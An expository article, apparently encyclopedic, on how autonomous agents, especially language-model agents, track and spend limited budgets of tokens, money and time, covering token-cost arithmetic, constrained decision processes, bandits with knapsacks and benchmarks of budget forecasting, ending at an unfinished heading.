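# How autonomous agents handle limited fuel, money, compute and time

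## What counts as a budget, and how an agent learns what is left

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A warehouse robot, for example, is limited by its battery, a deep-space probe by its propellant, a trading program by its capital, and a language model set to repair software by its computing allowance. Most also have a deadline. A budget is a stated amount of such a resource that the agent may use on a task.

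Engineers usually program a robot or spacecraft with rules for using its resources, but language-model agents rarely have such rules. The model chooses each step based on the text in its context, so the resources it uses depend on how it interprets that text.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent through its harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its requests and feeds back the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to an outside function such as a command, a web search or a payment. The harness executes any tool call, appends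 the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control returns to the user.

Nothing in this loop compares spending with a limit. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tool calls, and Bolin notes that a model may request hundreds before it returns control. A limit exists only if someone adds one to the harness or the prompt. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes calls to a language model as "stateless", meaning that the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. The harness has to supply the full record each time, so the agent can only know about its own spending if that information is in the record or available through a tool.

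### Kinds of budget

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents can predict how much they will use, separates internal from external budgets. An internal budget covers what the agent uses by computing, chiefly tokens, the units of text (about four characters each in English) that models read and write and that providers bill for. An external budget covers the money, fuel, stock or time that the agent's actions use up in the world. External budgets tend to come several at once and to affect one another. In the paper's warehouse simulation, the agent has limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. Holding more stock can raise revenue but fills the warehouse, and borrowing provides cash now but requires repayments later.

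One action often draws on both kinds. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, lists a web search at one cent plus the charge for the tokens in the results. Those tokens count again as input on later turns.

Limits also differ in who enforces them. Something outside the agent stops the spending at a hard limit, whereas operators tell the agent about a soft limit and trust it to comply. Anthropic's API has one of each. *Task budgets* describes a soft allowance of tokens for a whole task, which the model may exceed if stopping would be worse than finishing what it is doing. A separate setting, max_tokens, is a hard limit that cuts a response off wherever it is. It applies to a single request, and a task may take many, so an agent can stay under the hard limit every time and still far exceed the soft one. A hard limit protects whoever is paying, but it may leave a half-edited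 file behind. A soft limit gives the agent room to finish in good order, but it is useful only to the extent that the agent tends to do so.

Budgets also differ in whether the resource can be replenished. Burnt propellant and spent money are gone, while a battery can be recharged. An agent can run its battery low many times, provided it always keeps a reserve, the part of the budget it holds back for steps that must still be possible later, such as the drive home. An agent that runs on propellant gives up some later manoeuvre with every burn. Language-model agents have budgets of both sorts. Space in the context window, which is the most text a model can take in on one call, can be recovered. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, an operation called compaction. The tokens already used do not come back, so Anthropic's task budget keeps counting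 across a compaction. Time differs from these other budgets because it runs down even while the agent does nothing.

### Three ways of knowing the balance

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, distinguish the budget, which is fixed in advance, from the cost, which is what the run consumes. The balance is the budget minus the cost, and an agent can read it from a display, query it or work it out itself.

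A language model's equivalent of a fuel gauge is a line of text that the harness inserts. Liu and colleagues add one after every tool result, giving the calls used and the calls remaining for each tool. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, state the total and the remainder in plain language at every turn. Anthropic's servers insert a running countdown once a developer has set a task budget. Such a display can change the model's behaviour, so experimenters switch it on and off to test its effect separately.

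With a query, the agent has to look up what is left, for example by checking a clock, a bank balance or a usage meter. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents manage their running time, gave every agent a way to look up the time, and supplied a callable clock for the question-answering tasks that had no other tools. The answer is exact only at the moment of the query, and each query uses another tool call.

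An agent that isn't told how much of its budget is left has to estimate it from the record of the run. How well this can work depends on the resource. The agent can count turns in the transcript and roughly estimate tokens from the length of the text, but the transcript holds almost no trace of elapsed time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains this by distinguishing a model's active and standby states. While it generates text, a model could in principle convert tokens into seconds if it had a figure for its own speed. While it waits for a person, it produces nothing it could count. Unless someone adds a timestamp, a reply typed in ten seconds and the same reply typed after a night's sleep reach the model as identical text.

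*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that, in tests of 18 models, agents often ignored the time between messages when deciding whether to call a tool, so they relied too much or too little on what they had looked up earlier. In the simulated negotiations of *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. Under a clock limit, they often did much better when they were shown the remaining time. A lack of information about the time, rather than poor bargaining skill, would explain this pattern.

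A language model has no built-in clock or usage meter. The provider counts the tokens used in every call and returns the total with each response, but that count goes to the harness and reaches the model only if someone adds it to the model's input. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, that automatically receive a note of their remaining context after each tool call. Newer Claude models get no such note, so a developer who wants them to have a figure must set a budget explicitly.

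### Why token costs grow faster than the work

Since the model rereads the full record on every call, each turn pays again for all the turns before it. Suppose that each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first call reads 2,000, the second 4,000, the fiftieth 100,000. Fifty turns have then produced 100,000 tokens of new text, but the model has read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 tokens.

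If each turn adds k tokens and the agent rereads all the earlier text, it reads k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n turns, which grows roughly with the square of n. At 2,000 tokens per turn, an agent reads 10,100,000 tokens over 100 turns, about four times as many as over 50 turns, for twice the new text.

An agent that estimates by proportion will therefore forecast too low a total. After 25 of the 50 turns, it is halfway through the work but has read only 650,000 tokens, about a quarter of the eventual total. Doubling that figure gives a forecast of 1,300,000, roughly half of what the run will take.

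Providers soften the effect by caching. They store the processed form of text that the model has already read, and bill for rereading it at a lower rate. On most of its models Anthropic charges a tenth of the ordinary input price, and on some a twentieth or a fortieth. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record a cut in October 2026 to a twentieth on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which makes $0.10 per million tokens against $2 for fresh input and $2.50 for fresh input that goes into the store. At those rates the fifty-turn run costs $5.10 without caching. With it the run costs about 50 cents, of which half pays for the 100,000 new tokens and half for the 2,450,000 reread ones. (The sum treats all new text as input. The part that the model itself writes costs more.)

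The discount lowers the bill, but the bill still grows quadratically because the provider charges for every stored token on every call. At 500 turns, or a million tokens of record, rereading would make up about nine-tenths of the bill. Bolin writes that caching makes the work of running the model linear instead of quadratic, but he is describing computation, not the bill. The discount applies only while the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same, so even changing the list of tools in the middle of a run forfeits it.

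Usage records support this arithmetic. The larger of two public collections that Park and colleagues analysed has 14,036 coding-agent sessions, which averaged 140,000 tokens and 87 steps, so the example above is, if anything, small. Rereading stored text took up to 73% of the total cost. Among runs with similar amounts of text, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. Once a session has 100,000 tokens on record, even a trivial file search can cost as much as 10,000 tokens of new input.

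A token budget may not count the tokens that a model rereads on later turns. Anthropic's countdown deducts each token once, when the model writes it or first reads it, so over the fifty turns it would fall by 100,000 while the provider billed for 2,550,000. Lin and colleagues also count only fresh tokens. Lamb and colleagues count only the tokens that the model generates, which leaves out tool results. "A budget of 100,000 tokens" therefore means different things in different studies, and it doesn't correspond to a fixed sum of money in any of these three.

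### Four abilities

Keeping to a budget looks like a single skill, but it takes at least four, and researchers have learned to test them apart.

An agent has to estimate how much of its budget a task will use. Lin and colleagues use "budget awareness" to mean the ability to judge, during the task, how much more it will take and whether the agent can still finish. The amount needed can vary widely even between runs of the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted 500 software repairs four times each. When the same model repeated the same repair, the most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many.

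An agent has to track its remaining budget, either by reading a displayed balance or by keeping its own count of what it has spent. It also has to divide that budget between steps, since an agent that knows it has ten searches left can still use all ten on the first of three questions. Formal models of spending mostly address this second task.

An agent also has to stop when further spending is useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a search tool that had been made to fail. When asked, the models called its results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of the questions, and otherwise mostly searched until their steps ran out. Losing count does not seem to explain this, at least for three small models that still did not stop when the running count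 was written into their prompt. The basic prompt did not mention a step limit, which excuses some of the persistence but not all of it, because small models that were told the limit still waited until the last permitted step to stop.

An agent can also stop too soon, even when its time estimates are accurate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe an agent with an hour to work that predicts it will take ten minutes, takes ten minutes, reports that it took ten minutes, and quits with fifty minutes unused.

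Underuse of this sort is also a failure, and it is harder to notice than overspending because it adds no charge. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on hard web-research questions. With a limit of 30 searches, it made 13.8 on average and got 10.5% of the answers right. With a limit of 100, it made only 14.2 and got 12.6% right. Unspent budget is a fault only when spending more would have improved the result. When Bai and colleagues compared repeated runs on the same problem, accuracy rose a little from the lowest-spending run to the next and then levelled off.

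### Two measures and how each misleads

Lamb and colleagues score their agents on two quantities. Compliance is the share of runs that end within the budget without being cut off. Within-budget success is the share that complete the task and stay within the budget. Either measure can mislead on its own. Suppose three agents each have 100 tasks and $1 to spend on each task. The idle agent does nothing. The other two spend 80 cents on each task they end within the budget, and one of them, the dogged agent, spends $10 on each task where it overruns.

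| Agent | Completed within budget | Given up within budget | Overspent, task failed | Compliance | Within-budget success | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | $0 |
| Dogged | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60% | $448 |
| Careful | 55 | 45 | 0 | 100% | 55% | $80 |

The idle agent ties for first place on compliance. The dogged agent wins on within-budget success, even though its bill is more than five times the careful agent's, because this measure counts all failures the same, however much they cost. Which of the two working agents is better depends on how the limit is enforced. If the harness cuts every run off at $1, the dogged agent's bill drops to $88 and its five extra completed tasks look like a bargain, but if the limit is soft, those five tasks cost $368.

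Neither measure shows whether an agent underuses its budget. The careful agent's 45 abandoned tasks may have been hopeless, or it may have been able to finish them with the 20 cents it had left, and its scores would be the same. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to make the agent keep working and see whether it can finish the tasks with the remaining money.

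## Theory: how a limited budget should be spent

The careful agent gave up on 45 tasks with 20 cents unspent on each. Whether that was right depends on what the best possible agent would have done with the 20 cents. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and the ideal agent follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. The designer can add a budget to this model in several ways, and the ideal agent behaves quite differently under each.

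### A task with a subgoal

Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 units for repairing a program. It can first look for the cause of the fault, and each attempt uses 2 units and succeeds with probability 0.3. Writing and submitting the repair uses 4 units. The result is worth 1 if the agent has found the cause and 0.4 if it has not. An agent with fewer than 4 units left can't submit a repair and earns nothing. Leftover units are worthless. Finding the cause is a subgoal, an aim that matters only because it serves the task.

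Bellman (1956), in *Dynamic Programming and Lagrange Multipliers*, set out a method that fits such problems. His version divides a resource among several activities. It computes the best return from k + 1 activities with c units in hand, using the best return from k activities:

fₖ₊₁(c) = max over x of [gₖ₊₁(x) + fₖ(c − aₖ₊₁(x))]

where g is the return from putting x into the extra activity and a is the amount this uses up. Since f depends on the amount left, the best action can change as that amount falls. The same method works when outcomes are uncertain. For the repair task, one starts from the smallest useful balance and works upward. Each entry below is the average value of a choice when the agent has not yet found the cause and acts as well as possible afterwards.

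| Units left | Finish now | Make another attempt first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.580 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.794 |

With 4 units left, another attempt is worth nothing, because even a success would leave only 2 units and finishing takes 4. With 6 units left, an attempt is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. The ideal agent therefore keeps a reserve of 4 units. It makes at most three attempts, then finishes with whatever it has, and earns 0.794 on average.

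By comparison, an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or runs out of budget can make up to five attempts, but it has enough budget left to finish only if one of the first three succeeds. The probability of that is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. Since the agent earns 1 if it finishes and nothing otherwise, its average earnings are also 0.657.

The persistent agent reaches the subgoal more often, finding the cause in 83% of runs against 66% for the agent with a reserve. But in the extra 17% of runs, it finds the cause on the fourth or fifth attempt and has too little budget left to use it.

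The fourth attempt uses units that the agent needs to finish, so the agent gives up a certain 0.4 and gains nothing. An agent that considers each attempt by itself misses this, because the fourth attempt uses as many units as the first, has the same chance of success and would add 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to the expected result if the agent could still finish. Ignoring sunk costs doesn't prevent the mistake, since an agent that looks only at the next attempt already ignores them. The mistake is also easy to miss in testing, because the two agents behave identically in the 66% of runs where one of the first three attempts succeeds.

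### A limit on average cost, and the price of a unit

The best-known formal treatment of limits is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a book by Altman, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021, first published in 1999). The model adds a second running total. Each action brings a reward r and also a cost c, and the problem is to

maximise E[Σr] subject to E[Σc] ≤ β

where E stands for the average over all the ways a run could go and β is the budget. (Many versions also discount later rewards and costs, which makes no difference to the argument.) There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

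The standard way to solve it is to turn the limit into a charge. The Lagrangian of the problem is

L(π, λ) = E[Σr] − λ(E[Σc] − β)

where π is the policy and λ, the multiplier, is a number that is zero or more. For a fixed λ the agent has an ordinary problem without a limit, in which it pays λ for every unit it uses. Bellman had already remarked that multipliers are tied to "marginal returns" or "prices". He valued them because a price could stand in for a variable. His recursion needs a table entry for every combination of balances, and with several resources it "founders on the reef of dimensionality". Charging for a resource removes its balance from the table.

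One can find the right multiplier, the penalty per unit of budget used, by trial. *Constrained Soft Actor–Critic for Joint Computation Offloading and Resource Allocation*, which applies the method to drone-assisted computing, describes the multiplier as a penalty that grows while the policy breaks the limit and shrinks while the policy meets it. At the solution, the multiplier equals the value of one more unit of budget, which is zero if the limit does not bind. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that under suitable conditions there is no duality gap, meaning that searching for the best multipliers gives the same value as searching for the best policy.

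In the repair task, each attempt uses 2 units and adds 0.18 of expected value, or 0.09 per unit. At any price below 0.09, the agent should keep trying until it succeeds. That takes 3.33 attempts on average and uses 10.67 units including finishing, which exceeds the budget of 10, so the price has to rise. Just above 0.09, the agent should finish at once and use only 4 units, so the price has to fall. No price makes the agent spend 10 units on average, and none makes it try three times and then stop, because a fixed price applies equally to every attempt.

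At a price of exactly 0.09 the agent is indifferent, and the best policy chooses at random, with the odds set so that average use equals the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why knowing the right price is not enough to find the solution. The solution is one of the policies that do best at that price, but many others do equally well, and some of them break the limit or leave reward uncollected. An agent may have to randomise to reach it. The abstract of *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* states that, with M limits, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises, so one extra action is enough for one limit.

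*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for how to weight the coin. When the budget β lies between the expected costs c₁ and c₂ of two neighbouring options on the best trade-off curve, the agent should take the one with the higher cost with probability (β − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁). For the repair task this is (10 − 4)/(10.67 − 4) = 0.9, so in 90% of runs the agent tries until it succeeds, and in the other 10% it finishes at once. Its average cost equals the budget of 10, and its average value is 0.94, compared with 0.794 for the agent that keeps a reserve.

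The agent earns 0.94 at this average cost by overspending in 31% of runs. Other policies earn the same amount at the same average cost, but all of them overspend in at least 24% of runs. A limit on average cost does not cap the cost of any single run. If half of an agent's runs cost 50 and half cost 150, the agent meets an average limit of 100 exactly, but half its runs exceed 100. Nine runs that cost 10 and one that costs 910 also meet the limit.

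This may be acceptable for a company that pays one monthly bill for thousands of runs, since cheap runs offset expensive ones. But a drone that lands with half its battery left cannot give that charge to one that has already run out. Most budgets that people give to agents are like the drone's, because the operator sets a limit for the individual run.

An average limit also makes the agent's plan inconsistent over time. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of a best plan is itself the best plan from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a limit on expectations can produce a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, and that limits on each individual run do not cause this problem. In the repair task, the plan after three failures is to keep trying, which the average limit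 allows because other runs used few units. If the agent solved the problem afresh at that point, with an average limit of 4 units, the best policy would be to finish at once.

### Limits on each run

An ordinary constrained Markov decision process fixes the budget before training, so a designer who changes the limit has to train the agent again. Carrara and colleagues avoid this with a budgeted Markov decision process, which makes the budget an input to the policy so that one trained policy can serve a range of budgets. Along with each action, the agent chooses the budget that will apply at its next step. They tested the method on a simulated dialogue system and on simulated driving. The limit still applies to expected cost, though, so a policy that spends 50 half the time and 150 the other half is still allowed under a budget of 100.

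To rule that policy out, the agent has to track what it has actually spent. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget z to the state. If we ignore discounting, z starts at the full budget and falls by the cost of each action. Since costs are never negative, a run that goes over budget stays over, so limiting the total is equivalent to requiring z to stay at or above zero at every step. The paper then changes the objective so that any step with z below zero carries an infinite cost. This turns the problem back into an ordinary decision process, in which Bellman's principle holds and the best action depends on both the state and the remaining budget. The table for the repair task is a solution of this kind.

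On a computer, the infinite penalty has to be replaced with a finite one that is large enough to deter overspending. In the repair task, an agent that nobody stops at the limit can continue until it succeeds and end with 1 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.6. If the one-time penalty for overspending is less than 0.6, overspending is still worthwhile. Designers must also choose the size of the penalty when they derive reward functions for language models from these theories.

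The reserve can also be defined formally. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) compares the remaining budget with the lowest expected cost that can follow each available action. If that cost exceeds the remaining budget for every action, the agent has no admissible move, and the state lies outside what the paper calls the feasible subspace. The reserve is the smallest budget that keeps the agent inside this subspace. In the repair task it is always 4, but a vehicle's reserve grows with its distance from the charger.

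Absolute limits can be more than an operator needs. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, bound the probability of overspending instead:

P(total cost ≥ α) ≤ β

where α is now the cost limit and β is the share of runs allowed to reach it. Such a bound is called a chance constraint. Suppose the operator of the repair agent tolerates costs above 10 in one run out of ten. The best policy makes three attempts. If all three fail, it carries on until it succeeds with probability 0.29 and otherwise finishes.

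| Limit | Average value | Average cost | Runs over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 on average | 0.940 | 10.0 | 31% |
| Over 10 in at most a tenth of runs | 0.854 | 9.0 | 10% |
| Never over 10 | 0.794 | 8.4 | 0% |

The operator gives up about 0.15 of value in exchange for certainty. Even under the strictest limit, the ideal agent leaves 1.6 units unspent on average because it stops once it succeeds.

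A chance constraint limits how often the agent overspends, but not by how much. Under the middle policy, the runs that go over budget cost 16.7 on average, and a few cost far more. Chow and colleagues therefore also consider a limit on conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. For the middle policy that average is 16.7, so a limit of 12 would rule the policy out. Both constraints again require a state that records the cumulative cost.

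Pooling different budgets under one limit causes problems, as pooling runs does. Lamb and colleagues observe that a policy can break the tight budgets and make up for it on the generous ones. In adapting the theory to language-model agents, they limit the probability of overspending separately for each budget size, each with its own penalty. Their approximate method for updating the penalties doesn't guarantee that these limits are met, and they conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

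Exact solutions are also hard to compute. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that checking whether any policy without randomisation can meet the limits is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Engineers often can't use a randomised policy because, as the post notes, it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for a random decision. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites 2024 work on limits that must hold with certainty at every step, which combines planning and learning algorithms with further hardness results and approximations.

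### Spending while still learning

So far the agent has known its odds and how much of its budget each action uses. When it doesn't, it has to use part of the budget to find out. The classic model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who must divide a fixed number of plays among several slot machines with unknown payouts. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds resource limits to this model. In each round the learner picks one of m options, called arms, and observes a reward and the amount of each resource used. Both vary at random, with averages the learner doesn't know. The process stops as soon as the total use of any resource, including time, exceeds its budget. One example in the paper is a shop with limited stock and a limited number of customers that has to discover what price to charge.

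Exploration does more harm here than in an ordinary bandit problem, because a wasted round also uses up stock or money that later rounds needed, by an amount the learner can't know in advance. The learner also has to look for good combinations of arms. Suppose there are ten arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of its own resource, with 100 units of each resource available. A learner that plays only one arm runs out of that arm's resource after 100 rounds, with a total reward of 100, while a learner that rotates through all ten collects 1,000.

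One of the two algorithms keeps a price for each resource and updates it during the run. In every round it estimates each arm's reward on the high side and its consumption on the low side, then plays the arm with the highest estimated reward relative to the resources it consumes, valued at current prices. These prices serve as the multiplier from the constrained decision process, and the agent learns them as it spends.

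Badanidiyuru and colleagues measure performance by regret, the gap between the learner's expected reward and OPT, the reward of an ideal agent that knows all the averages from the start. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of their algorithm is at most of the order of

√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B)

where B is the smallest budget, in units such that one round uses at most 1. They also prove that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the second term with ten arms and a budget of 1,000 is about 10% of the ideal reward. With ten arms and a budget of 10 it is 100%, which is no guarantee at all. An agent with ten searches and ten places to look is in that position, and it can do well only if it already knows something about where to look.

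The bandit model also differs from the repair task in when the agent is rewarded. In the bandit model, an agent keeps every reward it collected before the budget ran out, so running out does no harm in itself and the model does not require a reserve. An agent rewarded only for submitting finished work loses everything if its budget runs out first.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule to move a language-model agent from exploring to exploiting as its budget runs down. The agent answers questions by growing a tree of partial lines of inquiry, each with an estimated value V. It extends a line with probability proportional to V raised to the power 1/r, where r is the share of tool calls or of tokens left, whichever is smaller. With the full budget, the agent is twice as likely to extend a line valued at 0.8 as one valued at 0.4. With a quarter of the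 budget left, the exponent is 4 and the agent is 16 times as likely to extend the higher-valued line. On four question-answering benchmarks, the method with a small budget did better than parallel sampling with four times the resources. However, the exponent depends only on the share of the budget left, not on how much the agent will need to finish.

### When to stop thinking

Computation also uses up an agent's budget, and its only benefit is better decisions. In *Selecting Computations* (2014), Hay, Russell and colleagues trace the idea of treating the choice of computations as a decision problem back to Matheson's work in 1968, which borrowed from Howard's theory of the value of information. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into what they called rational metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their central definition, in which the value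 of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from carrying it out and then continuing optimally, minus the value of the resources the computing uses. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

Under this definition, a computation that can't change what the agent does has negative value, because it uses resources without improving the choice. Suppose the agent can take option A, worth 0.5, or option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0. Without further computation, it takes A. If it could check the value of B first, it would get 0.9 half the time and take A the other half, for an average of 0.7. The check is therefore worth 0.2 before subtracting the resources it uses. If A were worth 0.95, the agent would take A whatever the check showed, so checking would have no benefit, however uncertain the value of B was.

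Following the definition exactly is impractical. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, as Russell and Wefald acknowledged, and that researchers instead use "myopic" rules, which consider only the immediate benefit of the next computation. Such rules can stop too early. Suppose B is worth 0.9 if two independent facts both hold and nothing otherwise, and each fact has probability one half. After one favourable check, B is worth 0.45 on average, still less than A, so a myopic agent sees no value in the first check and takes A. But both facts hold a quarter of the time, and finding that out would raise the result by 0.4, so the pair of checks is worth 0.1 before subtracting the resources they use.

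Myopic rules can also stop too late if they subtract a fixed penalty for each step. Suppose the repair agent subtracts 0.05 for each unit it uses. An attempt then appears to be worth 0.18 minus 0.10, a net gain of 0.08, even with only 4 units left. The correct penalty is the drop in what the agent can still achieve, which for the last 4 units is the whole 0.4. Such a rule is safe under a hard limit only if it accounts for the remaining budget.

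### Known costs and an exact count

This theory describes what an agent should do with information that a real agent may not have. Sootla and colleagues subtract the exact amount each action uses from the remaining budget, but a language-model agent that isn't shown its remaining budget can only estimate it.

In the repair task, overestimating the budget lowers earnings more than underestimating it by the same amount. An agent that follows the ideal policy but counts 2 units too many makes a fourth attempt whenever the first three fail. It earns 0.657, which is 0.137 less than with an accurate count and no more than the agent with no reserve earns. An agent that counts 2 units too few stops after two attempts and earns 0.706, which is 0.088 less than with an accurate count.

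The amount of budget needed to finish matters just as much. Suppose finishing takes 2 units on half of the runs and 6 on the other half, and the agent learns which only when it tries to finish. The average is still 4. An agent that reserves 4 earns 0.652, because after a third attempt it can't finish on the runs that need 6. One that reserves 6, and so makes at most two attempts, earns 0.706. Bandit models do allow for options that use unknown amounts of budget, but they assume that the averages stay constant and that the agent can sample the same options many times. An agent usually finishes a given task once, and it has to set its reserve before it knows how much finishing will take. To set it well, the agent needs to estimate how high that amount could go as well as its average.

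## Probes: can agents predict what a task will cost them?

In a probe, researchers ask a model how much of a resource the rest of a task will use, then compare its answer with what the run actually used. The model never has to act on its answer. The broadest set of probes is BAGEN, by Lin and colleagues, which covers four kinds of task and both internal and external budgets.

### How BAGEN works

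The agent first works through a task without a budget, while the experimenters record the text of each turn and the number of tokens it used. This complete record is called a rollout. They then show the same model the record up to the end of the first turn, along with the tokens used so far and the total allowed, and ask how many more tokens the task will take. The model must give a range, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or answer "impossible" if it predicts that the agent won't finish within the budget. The experimenters repeat this for every later turn except the last, so a ten-turn run yields nine forecasts. Asking after the run keeps the tokens used for forecasting separate from those used for the task.

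If the run succeeded, each range gets a score. With R for the amount the run went on to use, and L and H for the two ends of the range,

score = max(0, 1 − (H − L)/R) if L ≤ R ≤ H, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the run went on to use 1,000 tokens. A range of 800 to 1,200 contains that figure and is 400 wide, so it scores 0.6. A range of 950 to 1,050 scores 0.9. A range of 600 to 950 scores 0 because it doesn't contain the figure. A range of 400 to 1,600 does contain it, but also scores 0 because the range is wider than the figure itself. An answer of "impossible" scores 0 too, since the run succeeded.

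Two of the four environments are small. Sokoban has a limit of 2,500 tokens. The player pushes two boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Search-R1 has a limit of 3,500 tokens and consists of questions that may need several searches. SWE-bench is a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Its runs can last 160 turns, and the token budget is the median for each group of runs.

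The fourth environment is the warehouse simulation, which limits dollars, weeks and storage. A business has no natural point of success or failure, so the experimenters paired each recorded run with a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all of which now have successors. They did little or no reasoning before each answer, so the results may understate what they could do with more.

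### What the forecasts got wrong

The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models. The middle column covers only runs that succeeded, and the last column shows how much the experimenters would have saved by stopping each failed run at the first "impossible" answer.

| Environment | Ranges that contained the true cost | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 9–46% | 11–48% |
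| Search-R1 | 0–37% | 0–19% |
| SWE-bench | 7–44% | 7–51% |
| Warehouse | 17–50% | 42–91% |

Even the best forecaster's ranges missed the true amount about half the time. Forecasters were told to make each range as tight as possible while still covering the true amount, but the prompts included no confidence level, so these rates can't be compared with a target such as 90%.

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success at tasks and skill at forecasting, and conclude that these are distinct abilities. The paper gives this figure for predicted cost ranges in one place and for judgements of feasibility in another. Warehouse has no success rate, so only fifteen pairs of model and environment can be used. Recomputing the correlation from their published scores gives about 0.45 for either measure, but with so few pairs, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to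 nearly 0.8. The scores show that the model that solves the most tasks isn't always the best forecaster. On SWE-bench, Opus solved 72% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 58%, but GPT-5.2's ranges contained the true cost 44% of the time and Opus's only 30%.

In all twenty pairs, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high, and weaker models were more optimistic. BAGEN counts only fresh tokens, so the bias can't come from rereading old text, which makes proportional estimates too low when reread tokens are counted again. Failed runs may explain part of the bias, because the count includes their forecasts and a run that never finishes keeps using tokens after the point where the model expected to be done. The bias doesn't extend to every resource, since Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that newer models mostly overestimate their running time.

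The forecasts did contain some information. In Warehouse, a simple rule estimates total use by multiplying the average use per turn so far by the total number of turns. The models mostly beat this rule for storage, but the rule was often as good for dollars. Seeing more of a run did not reliably help. Including the later turns improved Gemini's judgements of feasibility on Sokoban but made Qwen's worse on SWE-bench.

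The models' most wasteful error was not recognizing when a run would fail. After using 60% of the budget on these runs, they still said the task was feasible more than 70% of the time. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the budget, so stopping a Sokoban run at that point would save at most 500 of its 2,500 tokens.

### Whether failure is visible any earlier

Late alarms might mean that models overlook the signs of failure, or that the signs appear late. BAGEN can't easily separate these two explanations, because it labels every turn of a failed run "impossible", even though another attempt from the same turn might have succeeded. A model that correctly estimates a 60% chance of success will answer "feasible", and BAGEN will mark it wrong whenever the run fails.

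Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, looked for early signs of success or failure in 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. Their test takes one successful and one failed run on the same task and checks whether a monitor gave the successful one the higher score. After 20,000 tokens, the monitors were right half the time, no better than guessing. They included simple statistical models and a small language model trained for the purpose. In the largest collection, the agents had already executed tests in 88% of the runs by then. The monitors could partly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but they could not tell which attempt at the same task would succeed. A frontier model might detect more than these monitors did. Still, the best available answer at that stage may often be only that the task is feasible.

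Difficulty can be a sign that a task is hopeless, but some agents persist anyway. Bai and colleagues compared 100 software repairs that all eight of their models failed with 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed repairs than on the solved ones, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. Overconfidence may contribute to this persistence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance.

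### What early stopping saves

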